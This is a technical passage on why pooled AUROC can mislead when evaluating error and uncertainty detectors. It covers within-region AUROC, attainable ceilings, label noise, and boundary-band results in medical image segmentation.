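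The baseline is lower when errors are less concentrated near the boundary. In the DNA test by Karr and colleagues, the 1,791 sequences with a differently labelled neighbour contained 65% of the errors and 23% of the correct outputs. A detector that flagged those sequences without ranking them would have an AUROC of 0.71 on the whole test. An error score with a pooled AUROC of 0.75 would thus do little better than a yes-or-no test for nearness to the model's boundary.

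### Why the regional figures don't average to the pooled one

A pooled figure can fall outside the range of the figures for its parts. Statisticians call a measure collapsible if its value for a population is a weighted average of its values for the strata. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) gives the odds ratio, which compares the odds of an outcome with a treatment to the odds without it, as an example of a measure that is not collapsible. In the example, a drug's odds ratio is 0.166 among men and 0.167 among women but about 0.26 in the whole population, which makes the drug look weaker than it is in either sex.

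AUROC isn't collapsible either. The detector that only recognises the region has an AUROC of 0.5 in both regions but 0.877 overall, which can't be a weighted average of the two. A and B also have higher pooled AUROCs than either of their regional ones. Sudjianto and Liu explain that this happens because averaging the groups' AUROCs leaves out every pair whose members come from different groups. In the example of 10,000 inputs, those are 78% of all pairs. Movahhedrad and colleagues also cite *Collapsibility of performance metrics in clinical predictive AI* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026), which addresses the same problem in medicine and also separates within-group from cross-group comparisons.

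Sudjianto and Liu illustrate the problem with six cases in two clusters, which form nine positive-negative pairs. The score ranks one pair in the wrong order, so the pooled AUROC is 8/9, or 0.889. But that pair is one of only two within the second cluster, where the AUROC is 0.5.

They contrast AUROC with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Each input contributes its own term to the Brier score without any comparison to other inputs, so the overall score is the average of the regional scores, weighted by the number of inputs. Log loss, another measure of predicted probabilities, averages in the same way. If the region-only detector outputs 0.40 and 0.01, its Brier score is 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24 in the boundary region and 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 in the easy region. The overall score is

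0.1 × 0.24 + 0.9 × 0.0099 = 0.033

The boundary region accounts for 0.024 of this, or nearly three-quarters, although it holds a tenth of the inputs. An evaluator can therefore see where the loss arises. The Brier score is not a substitute for AUROC, though, because it mixes how well the detector ranks outputs with how accurate its probabilities are.

Some published figures "by group" compare a group with the whole population, so they are not within-stratum AUROCs. Kallus and Zhou define a variant that compares one group's positives with the whole population's negatives, and *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* also proposes a group-level AUC that measures a subgroup relative to the population. Kallus and Zhou's variant averages to the pooled AUROC when each group is weighted by its share of the positives. But for detector A it gives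 the boundary region a value of 0.968, since each boundary error scores higher than all 8,910 correct easy outputs and, on average, half of the 600 correct boundary ones. A reader who took 0.968 for a within-stratum AUROC would wrongly conclude that A performs very well in the boundary region, where it does no better than chance.

### When the pooled figure is the right one

Pooled AUROC is still a valid measure of how well a detector ranks the whole population, and sometimes that is what matters. Suppose a hospital sends a diagnostic model's outputs to its specialists in a single list, most suspect first, and has no other way of telling hard cases from easy ones. Ranking boundary inputs first is then useful. Even the region-only detector would put 400 of the 490 errors in the first tenth of the list, and its AUROC of 0.877 fairly describes that ranking.

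But if the hospital already knows which inputs lie near the boundary and handles them separately, the detector only has to rank inputs within each region, and the cross terms describe comparisons that nobody makes. Movahhedrad and colleagues draw the same distinction for benchmarks made up of several tasks. Pooled AUROC suits a score that ranks examples across tasks, and an average of the AUROCs within tasks suits a score used only within each task. They ask evaluators to declare in advance which of the two they mean. In the example, A has the higher pooled AUROC, but B has the higher plain average of the two regional figures, at 0.75 compared with 0.725 for A.

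Medical prediction provides a real case in which the pooled figure is higher than every regional one. *Age, Sex, and Waist-to-Height Ratio Approach the Discrimination of Fifty-Four Model Inputs* tested a model that identifies people with high blood pressure in a Chilean health survey. This model is a diagnostic one rather than an error detector, but the arithmetic is the same. Its AUROC was 0.890 overall, and within age bands it was:

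| Age | AUROC | Reported interval |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 44 | 0.760 | 0.685 to 0.829 |
| 45 to 64 | 0.742 | 0.691 to 0.782 |
| 65 and over | 0.746 | 0.685 to 0.807 |

According to the study, this drop is expected when people are divided by a dominant predictor and does not mean the model is invalid. The study also cites the 0.864 reached by a version of the model without age as evidence that the overall performance is not an artefact of age. This argument is weaker than it looks, because other health measurements can contain much of the same information as age. But the general point is sound, since age does predict high blood pressure, and a programme that chooses whom to screen from the whole adult population should use it. A doctor with a 70-year-old patient already knows the patient's age, however, so the relevant measure of what the model adds is the 0.746 for that age group.

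### When pooling understates a good detector

The cross terms can also lower the pooled AUROC when a detector ranks outputs well within each stratum but gives higher scores in one stratum than in another for reasons unrelated to errors.

Lee, Park and Kang (2026) describe such a case in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*. An object detector draws a box around each object it finds in a photograph and names the object. The researchers want to flag boxes that contain a kind of object the detector never learned, such as a giraffe that it calls a horse. They score each box by its distance from the familiar classes, but this distance also depends on the size of the box. In a constructed example, half of the boxes are small and half are large. Familiar objects have an average distance of 10 in small boxes and 0 in large ones, while unfamiliar objects have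 averages of 12 and 2. The standard deviation is 1 in all four groups.

Within either size, an unfamiliar object outscores a familiar one 92% of the time. The four kinds of pairs are equally common, so the decomposition gives

¼ × 0.92 + ¼ × 0.92 + ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = 0.71

The 1 comes from comparing unfamiliar objects in small boxes, at a distance of about 12, with familiar ones in large boxes, at about 0. The 0 comes from comparing unfamiliar objects in large boxes, at about 2, with familiar ones in small boxes, at about 10. If a single threshold for all boxes is high enough to keep 95% of the familiar objects, it flags no unfamiliar object in a large box.

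Movahhedrad and colleagues constructed a more extreme case, in which a detector is perfect within every group but its scores depend mostly on the group's number. With K groups of equal size, each with an error rate of one half, the detector correctly ranks every pair from the same group and half of the pairs from different groups. Its pooled AUROC is ½ + 1 ÷ (2K), which is 0.75 for two groups and only 0.55 for ten.

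Pooled AUROC can even fall below chance if the regions differ greatly in error rate. For example, on the same 10,000 inputs, a detector could be perfect within each region but rate every easy input as more likely to be wrong than every boundary input. It would misorder every pair of a boundary error and a correct easy output. These are 76.5% of all error-correct pairs, so its pooled AUROC would be 0.235. If it ranked the boundary inputs first instead and kept the same order within each region, its pooled AUROC would be 0.988.

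A system that can tell which stratum a new input belongs to can correct for differences in score scale between strata. Lee and colleagues replace each score with its rank among the scores of familiar objects whose boxes are the same size and match in whether they touch the edge of the image. In their constructed example, a separate threshold for each size is enough to raise the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.92. For error detection, the system can rank each output's score among those of earlier outputs from the same stratum that are known to be correct.

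This correction also makes AUROC collapsible. When the correct outputs have the same distribution of scores in every stratum, an error's chance of outscoring one of them no longer depends on which stratum the correct output comes from. Movahhedrad and colleagues show that the decomposition then reduces to

AUROC after correction = sum over g of e_g × (within-stratum AUROC of g)

Each region is now weighted by its share of the errors. Detector A scores 0.184 × 0.95 + 0.816 × 0.5 = 0.58 and detector B scores 0.184 × 0.6 + 0.816 × 0.9 = 0.84, so B now ranks above A.

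The correction removes useful differences between regions along with the unhelpful ones. The region-only detector's AUROC falls from 0.877 to 0.5, even though its information would improve a single review list. A system that needs one list can instead use labelled examples to convert each region's scores into estimated probabilities of error. This puts the scores on a common scale and keeps the difference between an error rate of 40% and one of 1%. It requires enough known errors in every region, and the estimates for easy inputs would be rough with 90 errors among 9,000.

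## Does a low AUROC near the boundary show that the detector is bad?

A low AUROC near the boundary does not by itself show that the detector is bad. Even a detector that assigned every input its exact probability of error could have an AUROC of 0.53 there, because the inputs may all be about equally likely to produce errors, or their correct labels may be partly random. Mistakes in the test set's labels can lower the AUROC further. An evaluator can check for each of these causes before concluding that the detector is at fault.

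### The highest AUROC that any detector could reach

Let p be an input's true probability of error, given all the information available to the detector, and let m be the average of p in a stratum. If we draw two inputs independently from the stratum, with error probabilities p and p′, the chance that only the first output is wrong is p(1 − p′), and the chance that only the second is wrong is p′(1 − p). AUROC uses only pairs with exactly one error, and the average chance of drawing such a pair is 2m(1 − m).

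The best a detector can do is to give the higher score to the input with the higher error probability, because p(1 − p′) is larger than p′(1 − p) whenever p is larger than p′. The chance that the pair has exactly one error and that the detector ranks it correctly is then the larger of p and p′, minus pp′. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the gap between them, so over all pairs this chance averages m + ½E|p − p′| − m², where E|p − p′| is the average gap. Dividing by 2m(1 − m) gives

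attainable AUROC = ½ + E|p − p′| ÷ (4m(1 − m))

Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis proved in *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* (2008) that ranking by the true probability is optimal and that the best possible result depends on this average gap. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025), a study on training language models on human preferences, derives the formula in the form above. *Extending ROC Analysis to Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction with an Interval-Based AUC (iAUC)* (2026) calls the same quantity the optimal AUC and explains it as the limit set by the overlap between the two classes, here errors and correct outputs.

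If every input has the same error probability, the average gap is zero and the attainable AUROC is 0.5. If every probability is either 0 or 1, the gap is 2m(1 − m) and the attainable AUROC is 1.

### Narrowed range

When the error probabilities are spread evenly over a range, the average gap is one third of the range's width. The formula then becomes the one that Stern (2023), in *Alternatives to the ROC Curve AUC and C-statistic for Risk Prediction Models*, derived for medical risks:

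attainable AUROC = ½ + width ÷ (12m(1 − m))

Suppose the probabilities run evenly from 0 to 0.5, as they might for a two-class model that always picks the likelier label. A detector that knows them all gets these results:

| Error probability | Share of all errors | AUROC of the perfect detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 4% | 0.675 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 12% | 0.565 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 20% | 0.544 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 28% | 0.537 |
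| 0.4 to 0.5 | 36% | 0.534 |
| **All inputs** | 100% | **0.722** |

The five bands are equally wide, but one output can be many times as likely to be wrong as another in the lowest band, and at most 1.25 times as likely in the highest. The best possible detector rates as failing on Hendrycks and Gimpel's scale in four of the five bands.

Stern found that other symmetric distributions give nearly the same ceiling, roughly ½ + 0.28 × standard deviation ÷ (m(1 − m)) for values up to about 0.75. An evaluator can therefore estimate a stratum's ceiling from estimates of the mean and spread of its error probabilities.

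A narrow range of error probabilities lowers the ceiling, but the probabilities in a boundary region can vary widely. In the example of 10,000 inputs, the base model was wrong on 40% of the boundary region. If every input there has an error probability of 0.4, the ceiling is 0.5. If half have a probability of 0.1 and half have 0.7, the ceiling is 0.81. If the model has put its boundary at 55 instead of 50, as in an earlier example, the ceiling is 1 because the measurement then determines which outputs are wrong.

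Doctors call the same problem the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, trace it to a 1978 paper by Ransohoff and Feinstein, who warned that studies of too narrow a range of patients can misrepresent a test. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a pregnancy test that looks better at an antenatal clinic than in the wider community, which includes women in the first days of pregnancy. They also cite an exercise test for heart disease, in which a positive result multiplied the odds of disease by 17.0 in patients with a systolic blood pressure of 100 to 140, but by only 3.8 in those with 141 to 240.

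Usher-Smith and her colleagues prefer "spectrum effect" to the older "spectrum bias". One reason, given in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, is that an estimate from a narrow group is valid for that group. Likewise, an error detector's AUROC of 0.534 correctly describes how little its ranking helps someone who has only boundary inputs to sort, even when no detector could have ranked them better.

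### A benchmark from medical statistics

Medical statisticians can use simulation to check for a narrowed range. In *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016) take the probabilities a model predicts for a group of patients, draw random outcomes from them at least 100 times per patient, and compute the AUROC on these simulated outcomes. This is the AUROC to expect in that group if the predicted probabilities are right.

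In one of their simulations, a model's AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.88 in a population whose patients were more alike. The benchmark was 0.89, so the similarity between patients explained most of the drop. In another, the new patients varied more but the predictor had a weaker effect. The AUROC stayed at 0.92 while the benchmark rose to 0.96, so the model had a fault that could not be detected from the AUROC alone.

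They also tested a model that predicts death within six months of a brain injury. Its AUROC was 0.71 in the trial used to develop it, 0.68 in a study called SLIN, where the benchmark was 0.69, and 0.64 in one called PHARMOS, where the benchmark was 0.70. The range of patients explains most of the drop in SLIN but little of the drop in PHARMOS. In a third study, APOE, the model reached 0.85 against a benchmark of 0.73. The benchmark is a ceiling only if the predicted probabilities are right, and in APOE they evidently were not.

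These comparisons are easy to misread. *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome* attributes the gap between the observed AUROC and the benchmark to the mix of patients. In Nieboer and colleagues' scheme, that gap suggests wrong predictions, and a different mix of patients changes the benchmark itself.

The method has a more serious limit when applied to error detectors, because a well-calibrated detector always matches its own benchmark. Detector A, which could not separate errors from correct outputs in the boundary region, would assign every input there a probability of 0.4. Its simulated and real AUROC would both be 0.5, so it would pass. A benchmark computed from a detector's own scores can show that its probabilities are wrong, but showing that it lacks useful information requires estimates of p from a source other than the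 detector.

AUROC is also harder to estimate in small strata. *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters* (van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2019) describes a closed-form version of the benchmark that needs no simulation, and a recalibrated version that makes estimates for small groups more stable by pulling them towards the average. In simulated groups of 200 patients, the typical error of the estimated AUROC fell from 0.047 to 0.028. But in the group with the lowest true value, 0.664, the method overstated the AUROC by 0.051 on average. It would therefore tend to overstate the AUROC in a boundary region where a detector does unusually badly.

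### Labels that could go either way

Suppose half of all people would say a photograph shows a cat and half would say a dog, and the label is one person's answer. The model's prediction then has an even chance of being wrong, whether it is "cat" or "dog". Nothing in the photograph predicts the error, so a stratum of such photographs has an attainable AUROC of 0.5. The same thing happens when two experts trace the edge of a blood vessel differently, or when a question has more than one defensible answer.

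An evaluator can use repeated human labels to estimate how much of this ambiguity a stratum contains. For each image, the share of people who disagree with the model's answer estimates p, and the evaluator can put these estimates into the formula. But chance variation in the votes makes the inputs look more different than they are, so the formula can give too high a ceiling and make a good detector seem to fall well short. Suppose every image in a stratum has an error probability of 0.4, so the true ceiling is 0.5. With five labels per image, the formula gives an average of about 0.75. Even with fifty, as in CIFAR-10H, it gives 0.58.

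A safer method is to hold out one person's label for each image, rank the images by how many of the other people disagree with the model, and compute the AUROC using the held-out label as the correct answer. Apart from sampling error, the result cannot exceed the true ceiling, because the other votes contain no information about that person's choice beyond what the image provides. It can fall below the ceiling if there are few votes.

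Both methods assume that the official labels arose in the same way as the votes, which is often false. If the official label is the majority choice of fifty people, a photograph that 60% of people call a cat will usually be labelled "cat", so an error on it is much more predictable than one would estimate from the individual votes. If the official label records which animal was really in front of the camera, disagreement measures how hard the photograph is for people, and a model may use details that they miss.

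Another approach is to estimate the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach with the same input. It is an average, so it does not determine how widely the error probabilities vary, but it does limit them. If a two-class model is already as accurate as possible, no error probability exceeds 0.5. The spread is then widest when every input has a probability of either 0 or 0.5, which gives

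attainable AUROC ≤ 1 − m ÷ (2(1 − m))

A Bayes error of 40% in the boundary region would limit the AUROC there to 0.67, and one of 45% would limit it to 0.59. The limit does not apply to a base model whose error rate is above the Bayes error, because the extra errors are avoidable and a detector could in principle find them.

A simple way to estimate the Bayes error is to count how often an input and its nearest neighbour have different labels, but the count overstates the error. If each has a 40% chance of getting the less likely of two labels, the Bayes error is 40%, but their labels will differ 48% of the time. If the chance is 10%, they will differ 18% of the time. The overstatement grows if the nearest neighbour isn't really similar. A more accurate classifier provides firmer evidence. If the base model errs on 40% of boundary inputs and another model errs on only 25% of them, the Bayes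 error is at most about 25%, and ambiguity cannot account for all of the base model's errors.

### Wrong labels

A wrong label can turn a correct output into a recorded error, or the reverse. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, calculated the effect of random mistakes on a test set with as many errors as correct outputs. If e of the N labels are wrong, the AUROC moves towards 0.5 by about

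(e ÷ N) × |2 × AUROC − 1|

With 10% of labels wrong, a perfect detector would appear to have an AUROC of 0.90, and one with a true AUROC of 0.60 would appear to have 0.58. If the wrong labels fall on the most influential inputs, the shift can be as large as twice the fraction of wrong labels (2e ÷ N), or 0.20 here.

The assumption of equal numbers matters a great deal. Let a be the share of recorded errors that are real errors, and c the share of outputs recorded as correct that really are correct. If the mistakes are unrelated to the detector's scores, then

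measured AUROC = ½ + (true AUROC − ½) × (a + c − 1)

In the easy region of the earlier example, the base model made 90 errors on 9,000 inputs. If 1% of the labels there are wrong, about 89 correct outputs are recorded as errors, which is about as many as the real errors still recorded as errors. So a is only 0.5, and detector A's AUROC in the region falls from 0.95 to 0.72. The formula for equal numbers of errors and correct outputs would give 0.94. In the boundary region, where errors are common, the same rate of wrong labels would lower detector B's AUROC only from 0.90 to 0.89.

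Wrong labels may be much more common near a boundary, though. Usher-Smith and colleagues point out that people whose true value lies close to a diagnostic cut-off are more likely to be misclassified. Their example is diabetes, with a glucose cut-off of 7.0 mmol/L. If the measurement has a standard deviation of 0.3, a person with a true value of 7.1 will get a reading below the cut-off 37% of the time, while a person with a true value of 8.0 almost never will. Labels based on such readings will be wrong mostly near the cut-off. Human annotators may well make more mistakes on close calls too.

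If 10% of the labels in the boundary region are wrong, detector B's AUROC there falls from 0.90 to 0.82, but its pooled AUROC stays at 0.91. B's scores are higher in the boundary region than in the easy region, so B ranks boundary outputs mislabeled as errors above the correct easy outputs, and the pooled AUROC counts those rankings as correct.

Random labelling mistakes shrink every detector's AUROC by the same factor, so with enough data the best detector still scores highest. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) confirm this in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Natural Language Generation*, then analyse biased labels, which are wrong in a consistent way for certain inputs and can change how detectors rank. For example, ROUGE-2 automatically counts the word pairs shared by a model's answer and a reference answer. Common implementations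 return zero if either answer has only one word, so correct one-word answers count as errors. A detector that flagged short answers as likely errors would then look better than it is.

The researchers tested how much the choice of correctness measure can improve a detector's ranking by picking whichever measure favoured it most. Answer length, used as an error score, ranked among the top three detectors in 31% of tests under their reference measure and in 56% under the most favourable one. They recommend using tasks with exact checks, such as running a program's tests, and otherwise averaging the AUROC over several language-model judges. With one judge, the standard deviation of the AUROC could reach 0.04. Using four roughly halved it, but averaging does not remove a bias that all the judges share.

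For an existing test set, an evaluator can have experts relabel a random sample from each stratum without seeing the detector's scores. The evaluator can then estimate a and c and use them to reverse the formula above. The sample should include both outputs recorded as correct and outputs recorded as errors. Rechecking only the detector's apparent false alarms would favour the detector, since every corrected label would turn a false alarm into a correct detection.

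### Comparisons that do show a fault

A low AUROC is evidence against a detector when a clearly higher AUROC is attainable in the same stratum. This is easiest to establish on tasks with exact answers. Amit and colleagues built a benchmark of such tasks, including matrix multiplication and the translation of DNA sequences, where a program computes the single correct answer. Because the labels contain no mistakes and the answers are unambiguous, the attainable AUROC is 1 in principle, although a detector might have to solve the task itself to reach it. Across more than 50 language models, confidence scores often failed to separate correct from incorrect items, even for items as small as a single matrix entry. Label noise and ambiguity cannot explain this result.

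When the highest attainable AUROC is unknown, an evaluator can compare two detectors on the same inputs in the same stratum. If detector A has an AUROC of 0.5 in the boundary region and detector B has 0.90, the attainable value there is at least about 0.90, so A's low score is due to A rather than the region. This comparison doesn't require an estimate of Bayes error or repeated labels, but the stratum must contain enough errors to rule out chance, and the labels must not be biased in B's favour.

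B may do better because it uses information that A ignores. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* shows why this can raise the highest achievable AUROC. A detector that gives several inputs the same score can use only their average error probability, and averaging never increases the differences between inputs. Suppose all the photographs in a stratum have the same margin and an average error probability of 0.45, but half are blurred, with an error probability of 0.7, and half are sharp, with an error probability of 0.2. A detector based on the margin alone cannot exceed an AUROC of 0.5 in that stratum, while one that also measures blur can reach 0.75.

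A better detector may therefore exist even when two detectors perform equally poorly, since both may ignore the same information. For example, entropy and margin always have the same AUROC when there are only two classes, even if a different kind of detector could do better.

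## What do region-by-region tests of image segmentation show?

In most of these tests, uncertainty scores separate wrong pixels from right ones less well near an outline than over the whole image. The size of the drop depends heavily on the kind of image and the width of the band the evaluator draws around the outline. The score that does best over the whole image can do worst near the outline.

Segmentation suits this kind of test because the correct label changes at a visible contour, so evaluators can measure a pixel's distance to that contour instead of estimating it from neighbours or votes. Segmentation also produces plenty of errors, since a model that labels every pixel can make thousands on a single image, while the CIFAR-10 classifier described earlier made 708 on its whole test set.

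Researchers studied calibration by region before they studied error detection. In *Local Temperature Scaling for Probability Calibration*, Ding, Han and colleagues (2020) measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across pixels binned by confidence. On street scenes it was 7.79% overall but 22.79% within two pixels of a label boundary. Temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one constant, reduced these figures to 3.45% and 12.66%. Even after this correction, boundary pixels were worse calibrated than whole images had been before it. *On Calibrating Semantic Segmentation Models* (2022) also found boundary pixels less well calibrated than the other pixels around the same object.

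Pooled figures are still common for error detection. For example, *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.809, counting each pixel as an independent sample.

### Four datasets and nine models

Maganti and Gowda report results by region in *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation*. They used four datasets: DRIVE (20 test images) and FIVES (160), which are retinal photographs in which the model traces blood vessels, ISIC 2018 (519), which shows skin lesions, and Kvasir-SEG (200), which shows colon polyps. Their base models used four standard architectures (U-Net, UNet++, DeepLabV3+ and TransUNet). The main comparison covers nine dataset-architecture pairs, which they call cells.

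They compared three ways of producing an uncertainty map. Two are Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles, described earlier. The third, test-time augmentation, runs the model on flipped and rotated copies of the image, reverses those changes in the outputs and measures how much the outputs disagree at each pixel. The disagreement can be expressed as variance or mutual information. A fourth score measures how close the model's probability is to one half, which requires no extra runs.

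No method was best on every dataset. With equal numbers of runs, augmentation had a higher AUROC than dropout in all 24 comparisons, by 0.035 on average. Ensembles of five models did better than augmentation on FIVES and ISIC, worse on DRIVE and about the same on Kvasir. An earlier study of DRIVE, *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (Maganti, 2026), found a much larger lead for augmentation over dropout, 0.881 against 0.722. But it applied dropout only immediately before the output layer, which the later study shows makes dropout look worse than it is.

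### Boundaries and thin structures

The table gives results for augmentation, with variance as the score. The boundary band contains the pixels within 2 pixels of the outline. Thin structures are the parts of the vessel, lesion or polyp that disappear when its edge is moved inward by 2 pixels.

| Dataset | Share of pixels in the band | AUROC, whole image | AUROC, boundary band | AUROC, thin structures |
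|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRIVE | 26.7% | 0.858 | 0.717 | 0.694 |
| FIVES | 13.7% | 0.858 | 0.859 | 0.818 |
| ISIC | 1.8% | 0.867 | 0.602 | 0.552 |
| Kvasir | 1.4% | 0.897 | 0.618 | 0.547 |

The detector's whole-image AUROC is highest on Kvasir, but its AUROC in Kvasir's boundary band is not far above chance. With the edge trimmed by only 1 pixel, the AUROC on Kvasir's thin structures is 0.473, slightly below chance. That can happen if the model assigns high confidence to its predictions where it misses some narrow parts of a polyp and low confidence where it finds others.

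FIVES is an exception to Maganti and Gowda's general finding that the AUROC is consistently lower in the boundary band. Its two AUROC values are practically equal at a radius of 2 pixels.

The results by region also show where two detectors differ. On FIVES, dropout's AUROC over the whole image was 0.852 with 6 runs and 0.878 with 50, while augmentation's was 0.858 with 6. On thin vessels, dropout's AUROC was 0.664 and augmentation's was 0.818. Since an AUROC of about 0.82 is attainable on those vessels, the difficulty of the pixels doesn't explain dropout's low score.

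On DRIVE, the order of the scores reverses completely. These figures are all for augmentation, and the thin structures are those that vanish at 1 pixel:

| Score | Whole image | Boundary band | Thin structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.868 | 0.710 | 0.555 |
| Variance | 0.859 | 0.717 | 0.585 |
| Closeness of the probability to one half | 0.823 | 0.732 | 0.621 |

An engineer who chose by the pooled figure would pick mutual information, the worst of the three scores in both difficult regions. This is a milder, real version of the earlier example, in which detector A had the higher pooled AUROC but detector B was better near the boundary. However, the differences within the band are small and come from 20 images. The study's significance tests in this part compare augmentation with dropout and don't cover the three scores.

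### AUROC and a fixed review budget

Maganti and Gowda also measured the share of all errors that a reviewer would see after checking the most uncertain 20% of pixels. They compared augmentation with the simple probability score in each of the nine cells. In four cells, the score with the higher AUROC did not capture more errors.

AUROC depends on the whole ranking, but a reviewer who can check only a fixed share of the list just needs the errors to fall within that share. Suppose errors are rare. Score X places 60% of them a tenth of the way down the list and 40% a quarter of the way down, while score Y places 80% a tenth of the way down and 20% nine-tenths of the way down. X has an AUROC of about 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.84, and Y has about 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Yet a reviewer who checks the top 20% of the list finds 60% of the errors with X and 80% with Y. Measuring AUROC by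 region does not remove this problem, because it can also occur within a single region.

### Two observers on DRIVE

DRIVE has a second set of outlines, drawn by another expert. The two experts disagree on 5.3% of the pixels, and 91.7% of that disagreement lies within 2 pixels of a boundary. Many retinal vessels are only a few pixels wide, so the disagreement in this band can include whole vessels that one expert traced and the other left out, as well as small differences in where they drew an edge.

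The uncertainty maps were fairly good at predicting where the observers would disagree, with AUROCs of 0.813 for dropout and 0.817 for augmentation. But the band alone does at least as well. It contains 91.7% of the disputed pixels and about 23% of the undisputed ones, so a detector that marked the band and nothing else would have an AUROC of

½ × (1 + 0.917 − 0.231) = 0.84

This baseline has an unfair advantage because it uses an expert's outline, which a deployed system wouldn't have. Even so, the maps could be succeeding mostly because they show where the vessel edges are.

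On the disputed pixels, every score was close to chance at detecting the model's errors, with AUROCs of about 0.47. This follows partly from the labels. One observer labels each disputed pixel as vessel and the other labels it as background, so any output that is wrong by one observer's labels is correct by the other's. A detector with an AUROC of 0.47 against one observer must therefore have 0.53 against the other, and the average is 0.5 for any detector. The experiment also shows that the scores differ little according to which observer the model agrees with.

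Ambiguity does not explain most of the weakness near boundaries. Maganti and Gowda report that keeping only the pixels on which the observers agree removes less than half of the gap between the boundary band and the whole image. The same is true for thin structures.

That still leaves room for ambiguity, because two observers will often agree by chance on an ambiguous pixel. The remaining gap may also come partly from the narrowed range of error probabilities discussed earlier, which lowers the attainable AUROC in any band of similarly difficult pixels. Estimating how much of the gap is due to the detectors would take more observers, and the study had a second observer for only one of its four datasets, DRIVE. In *VALUES*, Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024) had already asked for test sets labelled by several people wherever a method claims to capture aleatoric uncertainty, and criticised earlier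 studies for relying on a single labeller.

It is also uncertain which observer's labels the DRIVE figures use. Maganti and Gowda say they defined errors in this analysis by the second observer's labels, but the boundary and thin-structure results are identical to those in their separate analysis of band widths, which covers all four datasets. The comparison among the three scores above is valid with either observer's labels, as long as all the figures use the same ones.

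### How wide is the boundary?

The AUROC for the boundary band is hard to interpret without the band's radius. As the radius on DRIVE grows from 1 to 4 pixels, augmentation's AUROC in the band rises from 0.625 to 0.783 and the band grows from 15% to 43% of the pixels. On Kvasir, the AUROC rises from 0.566 to 0.696. A wider band includes easier pixels, and AUROC compares each of them with the difficult errors near the outline, so the score regains some of the increase that comes from pooling easy and difficult pixels.

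On FIVES the band's AUROC rises from 0.773, well below the whole-image figure, to 0.894, which is above it. One possible reason is that some FIVES errors lie far from any outline and have low uncertainty scores. Those errors would lower the AUROC for the whole image but not for the band. An evaluator could therefore report that the same detector is weak or strong at boundaries on the same photographs, depending on the radius they choose.

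The choice of radius can also change which detector does better. On DRIVE, augmentation is ahead of dropout in the band by 0.005 at a radius of 1 pixel and behind by 0.003 at 4 pixels, though both differences are tiny. On thin vessels, augmentation's lead is a more robust finding because it stays at about 0.07 at every radius. Maganti and Gowda therefore don't treat any single radius as the right one.

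### Measures that use the location of the uncertainty

Measuring AUROC in separate regions is one way to account for location in the evaluation. *Spatially-Aware Evaluation of Segmentation Uncertainty* (Zeevi, Lieffrig et al., 2025) proposes measures that use location directly. It shows two uncertainty maps that score identically on the usual measures, although the uncertainty is scattered over the image in one and follows the edge of the organ in the other. AUROC over the whole image can't distinguish such maps because it compares pixels' scores without using their locations. If two correctly labelled pixels swap scores, one at the edge and one far from it, the AUROC stays the same.

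Their first measure, Boundary Uncertainty Concentration (BUC), uses a band around the outline that the model predicts:

BUC = mean uncertainty in the band ÷ (mean uncertainty in the band + mean uncertainty elsewhere)

Uniform uncertainty gives 0.5. If the mean is 0.3 in the band and 0.1 elsewhere, BUC is 0.75. The second, Boundary-Aware Expected Calibration Error (BA-ECE), sorts pixels by their distance to the true outline and compares the mean uncertainty with the error rate in each distance range i:

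BA-ECE = sum over i of w_i × |mean uncertainty in i − error rate in i|

The weight w_i is larger for ranges closer to the outline, and lower totals are better. A third measure, SPACE, blurs both the uncertainty map and the map of actual errors, then averages the difference between them.

Zeevi and colleagues tested the measures on prostate scans. They made two uncertainty maps for each scan by running dropout 30 times. One map used a high, fixed dropout rate, which spreads uncertainty widely. The other used Rate-In, a method that adapts the rate and emphasises boundaries, and they defined this map as the better one. The Rate-In map scored better in 95.8% of cases with SPACE, 91.7% with BUC and 89.6% with BA-ECE, compared with 83.3% with ordinary calibration error and 72.9% with AUROC. Only SPACE was significantly better than all the older measures. The number of scans is uncertain because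 the paper reports 36, but 95.8% is not a whole number of cases out of 36. It would be 46 out of 48.

The test favours BUC by design, because the researchers chose the "better" map for concentrating uncertainty at boundaries, which is what BUC measures. *Rate-In* (2024), which introduced the adaptive method, had already evaluated it with an earlier form of BUC.

A more basic limitation of BUC is that its formula doesn't include the errors. A map that marks only the boundary band gets a perfect BUC of 1 even if every error is outside the band. BA-ECE does use the errors, but only as an average for each distance range. The earlier detector that only recognises the region gives scores of 0.40 near the boundary and 0.01 elsewhere, matching the error rates. With those two regions as the ranges, its BA-ECE is 0, the best possible value, and its BUC is 0.98, but its AUROC within each region is still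 0.5. Both measures can therefore be excellent for a map that doesn't help a reviewer choose among boundary pixels.

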